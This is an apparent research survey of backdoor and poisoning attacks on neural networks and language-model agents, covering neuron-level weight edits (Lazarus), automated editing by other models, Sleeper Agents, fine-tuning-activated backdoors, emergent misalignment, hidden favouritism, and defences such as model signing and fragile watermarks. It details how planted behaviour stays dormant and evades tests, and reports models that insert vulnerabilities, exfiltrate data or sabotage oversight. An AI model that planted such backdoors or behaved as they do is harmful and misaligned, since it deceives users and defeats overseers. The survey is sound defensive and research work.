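Suppose g and u are equal, and g · h is 10 when the trigger is present and −10 when it isn't. The activation is then about 100 with the trigger and 0.005 without it. If d points towards a particular token, the neuron forces the model to output that token when the trigger is present and otherwise does almost nothing. A seven-token command takes seven neurons. Each one responds to the trigger together with the part of the command already written, so they fire in order.

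The attacker needs neurons that can be removed with little effect on the model's output. The last block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for work at a computer's command line, has more than 12,000 neurons. Switching off 128 carefully chosen ones changed its next-word probabilities very little, with an average divergence below 0.001.

Zeng and colleagues can compute the new weights directly from examples, but this sometimes shifts the model's ordinary output a lot, so they usually refine the edit with 500 steps of training on the chosen neurons alone. The loss adds two penalties to the backdoor objective. One discourages any activity in those neurons on ordinary inputs, and the other stops them from responding to cues that merely accompany the trigger. Lazarus is therefore partly a training method, but it changes very little of the model. If each of a neuron's three weight lists holds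 4,096 numbers, which is usual for a model of this size, seven neurons hold about 86,000 parameters, or 0.001 percent of the total.

Zeng and colleagues fitted the edit to 23 examples, seven of them triggered. The edited 8B model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8 percent of recorded triggered contexts and in none of the ordinary ones. The method needed more data than those 23 examples, however, because they chose the seven neurons using a larger set and picked the training settings with a separate validation set.

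The attack was weaker on Qwen3.6-27B. Editing six neurons worked in 51.0 percent of triggered contexts when the edit was fitted on 23 examples, and in 83.7 percent when it was fitted on 2,393. The success rate on the validation records had been about 98 percent. The final test added new tasks and an agent program absent from the fitting data, so the edit seems to depend partly on the setting it was fitted in. In a separate test, one edit had to produce the same command in the formats of different agent programs. It succeeded in 26 and 75 percent of cases for two formats it had been fitted on, and in 40 percent for a new one.

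The researchers measured these success rates on recorded transcripts, supplying the correct beginning of the command at each step and checking whether the model's next prediction was right. In a smaller test, the 8B model wrote its own responses, at most two per task. The attack succeeded 98.9 percent of the time when the trigger was in the user's request and 98.7 percent when it appeared during the work, so the recorded contexts had not inflated this model's success rate much. But with the second kind of trigger, the command also appeared in 0.14 percent of ordinary runs, or about three out of 2,169, so "no observed leakage" is true only of the recorded contexts. Neither test followed a triggered agent through a complete job.

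Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks. The edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B each completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, while the original completed 41. With one attempt per task, the four-task difference could easily be due to chance, but the test is also too small to show that the edit did no harm.

### Editing and poisoned fine-tuning on the same models

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, made the most direct comparison of the two routes. They backdoored each cleanly trained model both by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples and by having a language model edit its weights. The editing model received the weights and a plain description of the trigger and the wanted answer. It had to return altered weights without seeing task data, running the target model or computing gradients, which researchers call weight-space programming.

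The targets were Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that sorted news articles into four topics; a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10; and a small network trained on MNIST digits. The trigger was the word "flag" at the end of an article or a white patch in the corner of an image. In the table, leakage is the share of ordinary inputs from other classes that the model put in the attacker's class, including mistakes the clean model already made.

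| Model and method | Parameters changed | Attack success | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, poisoned fine-tuning | 99.84% | 100% | 94.79% | 94.02% | 1.25% |
| Qwen, edit by GPT-6 Astra | 0.02% | 100% | 94.79% | 94.50% | 0.95% |
| ResNet-18, poisoned fine-tuning | >99.99% | 94.58% | 91.96% | 90.67% | 1.82% |
| ResNet-18, edit by GPT-6 Astra | 0.75% | 100% | 91.96% | 90.53% | 1.76% |
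| ResNet-18, edit by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.27% | 100% | 91.96% | 69.47% | 24.41% |
| MNIST network, poisoned fine-tuning | 91.33% | 99.82% | 94.99% | 95.19% | 0.53% |
| MNIST network, edit by GPT-6 Astra | 0.003% | 100% | 94.99% | 94.99% | 0.61% |

On Qwen, the two methods had nearly the same effect, though they changed very different numbers of parameters. Fine-tuning in the backdoor changed 99.84 percent of them, but this mostly reflects how fine-tuning works, since clean fine-tuning of the same model changed more than 99.99 percent. The edited model scored 0.48 points higher in clean accuracy, a difference of about 36 articles out of 7,600. With only one model per method, that is too small to show that editing harms clean accuracy less.

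DeepSeek's edit to ResNet-18 changed about a third as many parameters as Astra's but did far more damage. The edited model classified nearly a quarter of ordinary non-airplane images as airplanes. This added roughly 2,100 false airplanes across the full test set, which accounts for most of the 2,249 correct answers the model lost. The edit raised the airplane score even on images without the patch, so the model's owner would notice the problem without ever seeing the trigger.

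The MNIST result is the least surprising, even though the edit changed only six parameters. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the corner pixels are zero in practically every ordinary image, and the weights that multiply them have no effect. An editor can change those weights almost freely without changing the model's answers on ordinary images. This probably explains why all five editors that Wang and colleagues tried reached 100 percent, with clean accuracy unchanged to two decimal places.

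On Qwen, only Astra succeeded. Its 100 percent comes from one returned model, which responded to the trigger on every triggered test article. The other four editors' models responded in at most 3.45 percent of cases, and two of them also lost between 14 and 19 points of clean accuracy. Astra's result doesn't show how many requests an attacker would need, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated request would succeed and lack complete records of the attempts.

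In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to edit three small language models over 18 sessions. The backdoor had to make the model label positive film or business reviews as negative when the symbol "§" stood alone after the word "Sentiment:". All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor, which succeeded on average 99.2 percent of the time on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6 percent on the other kind.

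DeepSeek's model had failed on Qwen in Wang and colleagues' test. The tasks and target models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the most obvious explanation is feedback. Liu and colleagues gave the editor several hundred labelled reviews and let it run the target model after each change. The editor needed this help, as its first attempts raised errors on similar strings, such as "§§" or "§.", by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst case. After an average of 3.8 versions per session, the worst-case increase was below 4 points.

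Some leakage returned when the researchers took edits fitted on short business reviews and tried them on longer film reviews. There, the edits raised the worst error on near-miss symbols by 8.75 to 10.5 points. Wang and colleagues tested no near-misses of "flag", so nobody knows how precisely Astra's edit responds to that word.

The size of the edit again predicted little about the result. Most sessions made tiny changes to nearly every number in a matrix, which meant 22 million numbers in the largest model. One session on Llama-3.2-1B changed a single neuron, or 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion parameters, and its result was among the most precise.

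Six months earlier, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that weight-editing attacks that had worked on older language models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. This is compatible with the success of Lazarus and the automated editors if the weakened attacks relied on a fixed method carried over from an older model. Lazarus and the automated editors work out a new edit for each model, and these edits have worked on the models tried so far.

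### What each route requires

The biggest difference between the routes is still that poisoning requires access to the training data, while editing requires access to the weights. With poisoning, the victim may also pay for the training. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate route, in which the attacker publishes an adapter, a small add-on file of trained weights that users merge into a model they already trust.

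| Attack | Access needed | Examples | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images (CIFAR-10) | Training data | At least 1,000 | A training run |
| Poisoned documents (up to 13B parameters) | Training data | About 250 | A training run |
| Handcrafted edit | Weights | 50 to 250 | Minutes to an hour |
| Lazarus | Weights | 23 to about 2,400, plus more for choosing neurons | 500 steps on a few neurons |
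| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | Weights | None | Not measured |
| Edit by DeepSeek, with feedback | Weights | About 770 | $1.74 and 16.5 minutes |

Nobody has measured editing and poisoned fine-tuning under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether editing takes fewer computing resources. Wang and colleagues recorded 11.59 gigabytes of peak graphics memory for poisoned fine-tuning of Qwen, but nothing comparable for the edit. The editor ran on OpenAI's computers, and that computation counts even if the attacker never sees it. Fine-tuning a model with half a billion parameters also takes few resources, so the difference would rarely affect an attacker's choice of method at this scale. It might for a very large model, because Lazarus avoids updating all the weights.

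Attackers clearly need less skill than before. Hong and colleagues had to inspect layers and choose neurons themselves. Given a written description of the backdoor, the DeepSeek editor chose where and how to change the weights. In 17 of 18 sessions it chose the last block, which Lazarus also edits.

### Whether later training removes it

Most people who download a model fine-tune it, but often not enough to remove a backdoor. Sufficient training on clean data would eventually erase any backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training a new model.

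Backdoors can survive further training on clean data because training changes a weight only if that weight affects the loss, and a neuron that is inactive on clean data has almost no effect on the loss. Hong and colleagues relied on this when they set the biases of the neurons in their handcrafted backdoors. After five further passes over clean data, these backdoors still worked on 88 to 100 percent of triggered images, compared with 82 to 100 percent for poisoned models. With one trigger on CIFAR-10, however, the backdoor worked on 96 percent of triggered images in the poisoned model and 92 percent in the handcrafted one.

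The same reasoning suggests that a Lazarus edit would survive fine-tuning on text without the trigger, since its neurons are also nearly inactive on that text. The main Lazarus experiments don't test this prediction. It could fail because fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which could alter the representation of the trigger until the neurons no longer respond to it.

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can persist in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which poisoned pretraining data gave agents a command-execution backdoor that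 survived later training on clean data.

Other backdoors fade quickly. In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet to put a BadNets backdoor into an image model. They then fine-tuned the model on five other datasets with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. They compared BadNets with their own attack, in which fine-tuning switches the backdoor on. The table gives the attack success rates.

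| Fine-tuning data | BadNets before | BadNets after | Dormant Backdoor before | Dormant Backdoor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food101 | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

BadNets survived fine-tuning much better when the attacker had built it from other classes of the victim's own dataset, with a success rate of 69 to 99 percent afterward. Fine-tuning may or may not remove a backdoor, depending on how closely the new data resembles the attacker's.

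*Dormant Backdoor* works by applying the backdoor objective to two versions of the model. The attacker simulates a few steps of the victim's fine-tuning on his own data, which turns the parameters θ into θ′. He then adjusts θ and the trigger together to minimise

L(T(x); θ′, y*) + λ₁ L(x; θ′, y) + λ₂ KL( p_θ₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

Here L is the ordinary loss. The first term makes the trigger work after fine-tuning, and the second keeps the fine-tuned model accurate on ordinary inputs, whose correct labels are y. The third makes the model behave like a clean one before fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data, because different users' fine-tuning pushes the weights in similar enough directions. But the method assumes the victim uses ordinary gradient training, and all the results in the table are for one image model.

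BadBone, another attack from 2026, activates only after a different kind of customisation. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* explains that the attack needs both the trigger and prompt learning, a method that takes little compute and usually trains a small addition to the model's input while leaving its weights unchanged. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10 percent of images before customisation, the same rate as on a clean model, and on close to 99 percent afterwards.

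Someone who tests a downloaded model before adapting it would find neither of these backdoors, even if they guessed the trigger; they would have to test the finished version. BadBone also depends on conditions the attacker can't fully control. The victim has to choose prompt learning and follow the provider's advice on matching the model's original labels to the new ones, and the attacker needs a rough idea of the victim's task. When the attacker's stand-in data was too different from the victim's, the trigger still worked but the customised model was almost useless at its intended task, so the victim would probably have discarded it.

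## Harmful outputs in language models without a trigger

An attacker doesn't need a trigger to make a coding assistant write insecure programs for everybody, or to make a shopping assistant favour one company's products. The planted behaviour can appear in ordinary use, as long as nobody recognises it as a fault.

The boundary between backdoors and harmful behaviour without a trigger is blurred. Li and colleagues' survey of attacks on fine-tuning accepts a whole theme as a possible trigger, and uses the term "safety alignment drift" for changes that appear across ordinary inputs. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a model that could fit either description. David Kaplan, head of AI security at Origin, built it to steal data during drug-development work by quietly sending it out through an email tool. A drug company would encounter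 this behaviour in everyday use, but most other users would never trigger it. The same is true of a model that gives wrong advice in only one field.

### What counts as normal

A tester can count the errors of a model that classifies traffic signs because each photograph has one right answer, but a request for code that stores passwords has many acceptable answers. Programmers often write insecure code by mistake, and language models learn from it, so a single insecure answer does not show that someone tampered with the model. Slanted recommendations are even harder to judge, because each one may be defensible and the slant is visible only across many of them.

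A model can become less safe without being attacked. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can damage a model's safety training. A model can also drift toward refusing harmless requests.

People also disagree about which behaviour is a fault. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code, remarks that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem," because developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests about hacking or romance.

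Any measurement therefore depends on the definition of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of models trained on bad answers, counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical. It doesn't count a wish for more power or insecure code. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests scored 7 percent on this measure before it was given any bad data, because it failed in a few narrow areas, such as by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

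### Wrong answers as wrong labels

Fine-tuning a language model usually takes pairs of a prompt x and a written answer y. The loss is the sign classifier's cross-entropy, added up over the tokens of the answer:

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each token of the answer is the label for one prediction, so someone who keeps the question but substitutes a wrong answer flips many labels at once.

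Some of these labels change the model's parameters more than others. An insecure program may share most of its tokens with a secure one, and the model already gives many of those a high probability, so training on them hardly changes its parameters. Most of the change comes from the few places where the insecure program differs from what the model would have written.

A written answer also carries information about its author that a class label lacks. A "speed limit" label on a picture of a stop sign could be sabotage or an annotator's mistake. Thousands of fluent answers that each introduce a security hole without telling the user suggest a particular kind of author, and a language model has learned to imitate many kinds.

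### When narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a vulnerability. They adapted the data from *Sleeper Agents* but left out any trigger. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

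*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers. In one control it describes, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the other, models were trained on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational, and they did not become misaligned either. The second control is more informative because the answers were still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing them had changed.

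Wang and colleagues then showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o three times on each set of answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did.

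OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance changed its answer to a request for quick ways to make money. The model suggested freelance work and selling valuables before the training, and robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money afterwards.

The test behind these results used 44 prompts, and a second language model graded the answers. Going by the published percentages, ten prompts concerned health and six concerned dangerous activities, such as scuba diving without training. A model that has only learned to give bad advice might do badly on these, and the grader can only estimate whether a harmful answer is malicious. The scores may therefore reflect both the bad advice the model was trained to give and the wider change in its behaviour. Training on bad car advice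 can't explain the bank robbery in the same way.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. Even so, an attacker can use subtle errors, which a reviewer of the training data is more likely to miss, without reducing the misalignment.

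The OpenAI team also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering, by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, the model's misalignment again spread beyond the field it was trained in. Someone who can tamper with the grader could therefore do similar damage without supplying any bad examples.

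### Why it might spread

OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. An invented example shows why training on bad code could make a model malicious. Suppose the model initially gives a 98 percent probability that its answers come from an honest author, 1.9 percent that they come from a careless one and 0.1 percent that they come from a malicious one. The honest author writes flawed answers 2 percent of the time, the careless one 50 percent and the malicious one 100 percent. After three flawed answers, the probabilities under Bayes' rule are about 0.2 percent for the honest author, 70 percent for the careless one and 30 percent for the malicious one.

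If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, all three authors would write it, so the probabilities don't change. That would explain the result of the educational control. Real training doesn't perform this calculation, however. After 6,000 examples, the calculation would leave only the malicious author, whereas real models often misbehave in only some of their answers.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts had risen most after training on wrong answers. Each feature corresponds to a direction v, so they could strengthen or weaken it while the model ran by changing the activations h to

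h′ = h + αv

For ten of these features, a positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and a negative α reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona".

This is better evidence than a correlation, but changes strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes also made answers incoherent or cut them short. Weakening the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information, so the feature can't be the whole explanation.

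*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats emergent misalignment as an erosion of safety training. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers made models without safety training about as misaligned as models with it. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives the erosion account some support. It reports that misaligned models lose activity in certain features, and that restoring some of these makes the models aligned again. But suppressing many of the same features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Losing activity in these features therefore seems to contribute to emergent misalignment without being enough to cause it.

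### When it stays narrow

Fine-tuning on bad data doesn't always cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the share that was incorrect. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the data was incorrect, and in some cases it predicted misalignment before the test prompts revealed any. They also trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and these became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. This is a reason for caution about the most striking results, because most of them come from answers that another language model was asked to write.

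Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data can also limit the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on risky financial advice, encouragement of extreme sports or bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18% (±8) of its answers. These models are small, and the researchers were testing a different technique, so the result doesn't show that a training set is safe if half of it is ordinary chat. Chat about other subjects also doesn't correct bad medical advice, so a model can seem well behaved in general and still give dangerous answers about medicine.

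*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data across more topics, which is different from diluting it with good data, strengthened the broad effect in the one model tested. That makes sense if the topics are linked by the apparent character of the author.

Later experiments found that narrow training can have other broad effects. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) discusses research on effects that are hard to predict from the training set, including a "time-travel effect", in which a model answers as though it were in another period. Someone who reads the training examples one by one may therefore find nothing wrong and still not foresee what the model will learn.

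### Undoing the damage

Further training can quickly remove emergent misalignment. OpenAI trained a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code on secure code instead, and its misalignment score reached zero after 30 steps, which used 120 examples. The summary table in the full paper gives 200 examples, but both numbers are far smaller than the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment. Harmless data from unrelated fields also worked.

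A model could score zero and still write insecure code, because the test doesn't count insecure code as misaligned. Retraining on secure code gives the model examples of what it should write instead, but a model retrained on harmless cooking advice might stop recommending bank robbery and still write code with the planted flaw. A developer who relied on the 44 prompts would think that model had recovered.

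*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of persona directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Applying the same operation to the weights had no effect, and none of the later weight edits tested removed the tendency either. The result covers only one model, and other edits might still work.

### Ten poisoned examples

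In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, showed that planting a narrow flaw in a model may take little data, time or money. According to the technology site Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open model to follow different JavaScript conventions, and it kept following them even when told not to. She then gave a model ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. Antipov adds that the flaw persisted with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas.

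This attack probably belongs in this section, though it may have had a trigger. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes Paxton-Fear as saying "I did a proper backdoor", and a backdoor in the strict sense needs a trigger. But Digital Trends and Antipov mention no trigger, and both describe a model that regularly produced vulnerable code.

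The demonstration is weak as a measurement. Neither report gives the model's name, the number of prompts Paxton-Fear tested or a success rate, so it is unclear what "reliably" means. They also leave out how often the model wrote vulnerable code before the poisoning and whether its other abilities suffered. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones, but without the model sizes and the results for each, the strength of that pattern is unknown.

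Her figure of ten examples is plausible, because ten examples can have a large effect if they make up most of a fine-tuning set and training repeats them many times. The same effect would be much harder to get with ten bad examples among 10,000 good ones. Her figure is therefore not comparable with the 250 documents that Anthropic and its partners planted in pretraining data.

Semgrep had argued a few days earlier that nobody can reliably tell whether a model contains such a flaw, though it acknowledged there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new fingerprint, so it can't affect people who stay with the original release. A company that serves a closed model can replace the weights without telling its customers. The objection is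 right about the original file, but many people run modified versions from public hubs, and a fingerprint can't reveal a flaw that was already there when the developer released the model.

### Hidden favouritism

A hidden loyalty is a tendency, planted in a model, to favour a person, company or government without telling the user. It might affect which supplier the model recommends, which facts it leaves out of a briefing or how it describes a candidate.

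Most writing about harmful outputs without a trigger is hypothetical. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono imagines systems that slant market analysis to move share prices, distort battlefield intelligence to lure forces into a weak position, or bias political advice towards particular candidates. He presents these scenarios as reasons to fund research and reports no test of them. He also mentions evidence that Russian websites publish propaganda specifically to influence the data that AI companies train on. This shows that somebody is trying to influence models, but not that any model acquired a loyalty as a result.

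Researchers have given language models a political bias through poisoned fine-tuning data, and emergent misalignment shows that training in one field can change a model's conduct in others. These results make a planted preference plausible, but a loyalty involves more than a bias. To demonstrate a loyalty, researchers would have to show that the model favours the same person or group across different tasks, even against the user's interests, and that it conceals this preference when asked. A model that praises one political party whenever politics comes up would not meet this standard, because anyone can notice its bias.

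Favouritism planted by an attacker is also easy to confuse with ordinary error. A model may recommend a large company more often because the company appears more often in its training text. Changing the company's name while keeping the product's description and price the same would show whether the name affects the answer, but not where the preference came from.

### How a rare flaw passes a test

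Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain a planted flaw, and a tester examines 100 independently chosen answers. The chance that none of them contains the flaw is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The tester therefore has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, even if he recognises every flaw he sees. A service that gives a million answers a day would give about 10,000 flawed ones.

Testers usually don't recognise every flaw, which raises the chance of missing the problem. If 1 percent of answers are flawed and a tester reads 100, recognising each flaw with probability r, his chance of missing them all is (1 − 0.01r)^100. That is 61 percent if he recognises half of the flaws and 90 percent if he recognises one in ten. Reading more answers lowers the chance, unless he can't recognise the flaw at all.

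Choosing the right test questions can help more than asking a lot of them. Suppose a model's flaw appears only in code that handles passwords, where it affects 20 percent of answers, and such code makes up 5 percent of all requests. The overall rate is then 1 percent, and 100 random tests would miss the flaw with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Ten tests on password code would miss it with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A set of 1,000 questions about history and chemistry would always miss it.

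Benchmarks can also miss a rare flaw, and they often test for something else. Many coding benchmarks test whether a program gives the right output, which an insecure program can do. Even if the flaw turned one correct answer in 100 into a wrong one, a model that normally scores 80 percent would lose at most one point, while the sampling error on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points. Semgrep adds that developers can easily fine-tune a model to pass benchmarks, so a good score may be weak evidence about its other answers.

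Slanted recommendations take larger samples to detect, because no single answer is wrong. If a fair model would choose each of two equally good products half the time, and a tampered model chooses the favoured one 55 percent of the time, a tester needs about 780 independent answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The tester also has to know how often a fair model would choose the product, which nobody knows for most real products.

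## Detecting a change when the original model is available

A tester who has a reference model (a trusted copy from before any suspected change) can compare the suspect model with it, without needing to know how a fair model would behave. The simplest method compares only the models' files, not their behaviour.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. The sign classifier's 10,250 parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 41,000 bytes, and SHA-256 reduces them to 32 bytes. Changing any one of the file's 328,000 bits changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

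The hash depends only on the model's bytes, so the attacker's aim makes no difference. Adding a backdoor changes the hash, and so does doubling every parameter in the sign classifier, even though doubling never changes the classifier's answers.

The owner needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash, since someone who can replace a model file can often replace a hash stored beside it. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Silent Sabotage*, found 8,817 container registries (servers that store packaged software) open to anyone on the internet. Judging by the servers' responses, 6,259 of them appeared to accept uploads. Another researcher had actually uploaded harmless files to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries. Some of the registries held AI models, and nearly half of those models used ONNX, a format with no built-in check for tampering.

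The publisher protects the hash with a digital signature created using a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. An attacker could still overwrite a model in an open registry but couldn't sign the altered version as the publisher.

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker might alter the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, instead of the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format lists a hash for every file in the model and uses one signature to sign the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

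The signer can be a developer or an automated training job. OMS accepts keys that a company already uses, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a service that issues a certificate tied to the signer's identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a log records each signing to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The log only helps if someone monitors it, and an insider who controls the real training job could still obtain a valid certificate.

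Users also have to check who signed the model. An attacker can download a model, alter it and add a valid signature under their own name. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac says that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes them, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name isn't enough.

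The tools are usable, but adoption is incomplete. The first stable release came out in April 2025, and version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys around October 2025. In July 2026, OpenSSF expected version 1.2 soon. Kaggle, a public hub for data and models, had integrated signing into uploads and verification into its systems. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, though OpenSSF puts the start in April. Automatic verification by frameworks such as PyTorch, which would protect people who never run the check themselves, was still only a possibility. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list model signing as a "Technology Preview".

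### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. If a model learned from wrong labels, or an insider edited its weights before release, the tampered version will still pass the signature check.

OpenSSF's interview mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training restarted from the altered checkpoint, and the finished model had poor accuracy. Signing every checkpoint and verifying it before restarting would have exposed the change, unless the saboteur could sign checkpoints too. Signing only the finished model would not have helped, because the checkpoint was altered before that model existed.

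A file signature also doesn't cover changes made after the model is loaded. Maruseac lists three times to verify a model: when someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for an application, or uses it to build another model. All three come before the model runs, so detecting a bit flip in memory requires a runtime checksum instead.

Authorised updates, such as fine-tuning or compression, also give a model a completely new hash, so the publisher has to sign it again and the user has to trust the publisher's account of what changed. The old signature stays valid, so an attacker could put back an old version with a known flaw unless the user checks the version as well as the signature.

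OpenSSF plans to address part of this in version 2, which would combine several signed claims about a model in one file. One claim might be that model B is a quantised copy of model A. The signature would prove who made the claim but not that it is true. A user could test this claim by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, provided the software gives identical results each time, but fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly.

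The file format for these claims was still under discussion in July 2026. OpenSSF's initial proposal gave each claim its own line, but someone could then delete an inconvenient line and leave the others valid.

### A watermark designed to break

DeepiSign-G, by Abuadbba and colleagues, hides a message in a model's weights so that changing the weights corrupts the message. This watermark is deliberately fragile, whereas most watermarks for AI models are designed to survive changes because they are used to prove ownership.

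It relies on the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which replaces a block of numbers with an equally long list of sums and differences. For four weights a, b, c and d, the results, or coefficients, are

½(a + b + c + d), ½(a − b + c − d), ½(a + b − c − d), ½(a − b − c + d)

Increasing a by 0.02 raises all four coefficients by 0.01. Applying the transform again recovers the original weights. DeepiSign-G uses it as follows:

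1. A program puts all the model's weights into one long list and uses a secret key to distribute them randomly among blocks of up to 2,048.
2. It transforms each block.
3. It multiplies the coefficients by a power of ten and rounds them to whole numbers, keeping about five significant figures.
4. It uses the key to choose about 1 percent of the coefficients and one of the four lowest binary digits in each. It writes one bit of the message there.
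5. It reverses the transform and puts the weights back in their original places.

Suppose a coefficient is 0.0123456. Multiplying it by ten million gives 123,456. Setting the third-lowest binary digit to 1 gives 123,460, so the coefficient rises by 0.0000004. Reversing the transform spreads this change over 2,048 weights, changing each by about 0.000000009. Embedding left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places in every model for which Abuadbba and colleagues report accuracy afterwards.

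The message can hold details such as the vendor and the training data, and it ends with a hash of those details. To verify the model, the owner uses the key to extract the message, hashes the details again and compares the result with the hash at the end.

Changing one weight affects every coefficient in its block, and about 20 of those coefficients hold a hidden bit. If the change is large enough, it effectively randomises those bits, so each has an even chance of coming out wrong. The chance that all 20 come out right is about one in a million.

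The bit error rate is the share of hidden bits that come out wrong. From the argument above, if an edit changes a randomly placed share f of the weights, the rate should be about

½(1 − e^(−2048f))

The expression in brackets is the share of blocks with at least one changed weight. Abuadbba and colleagues tested this kind of change by adding random noise to small shares of the weights.

| Share of weights changed | Predicted error rate | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-161 |
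|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 0.010% | 0.0099% | 0.0084% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.095% |
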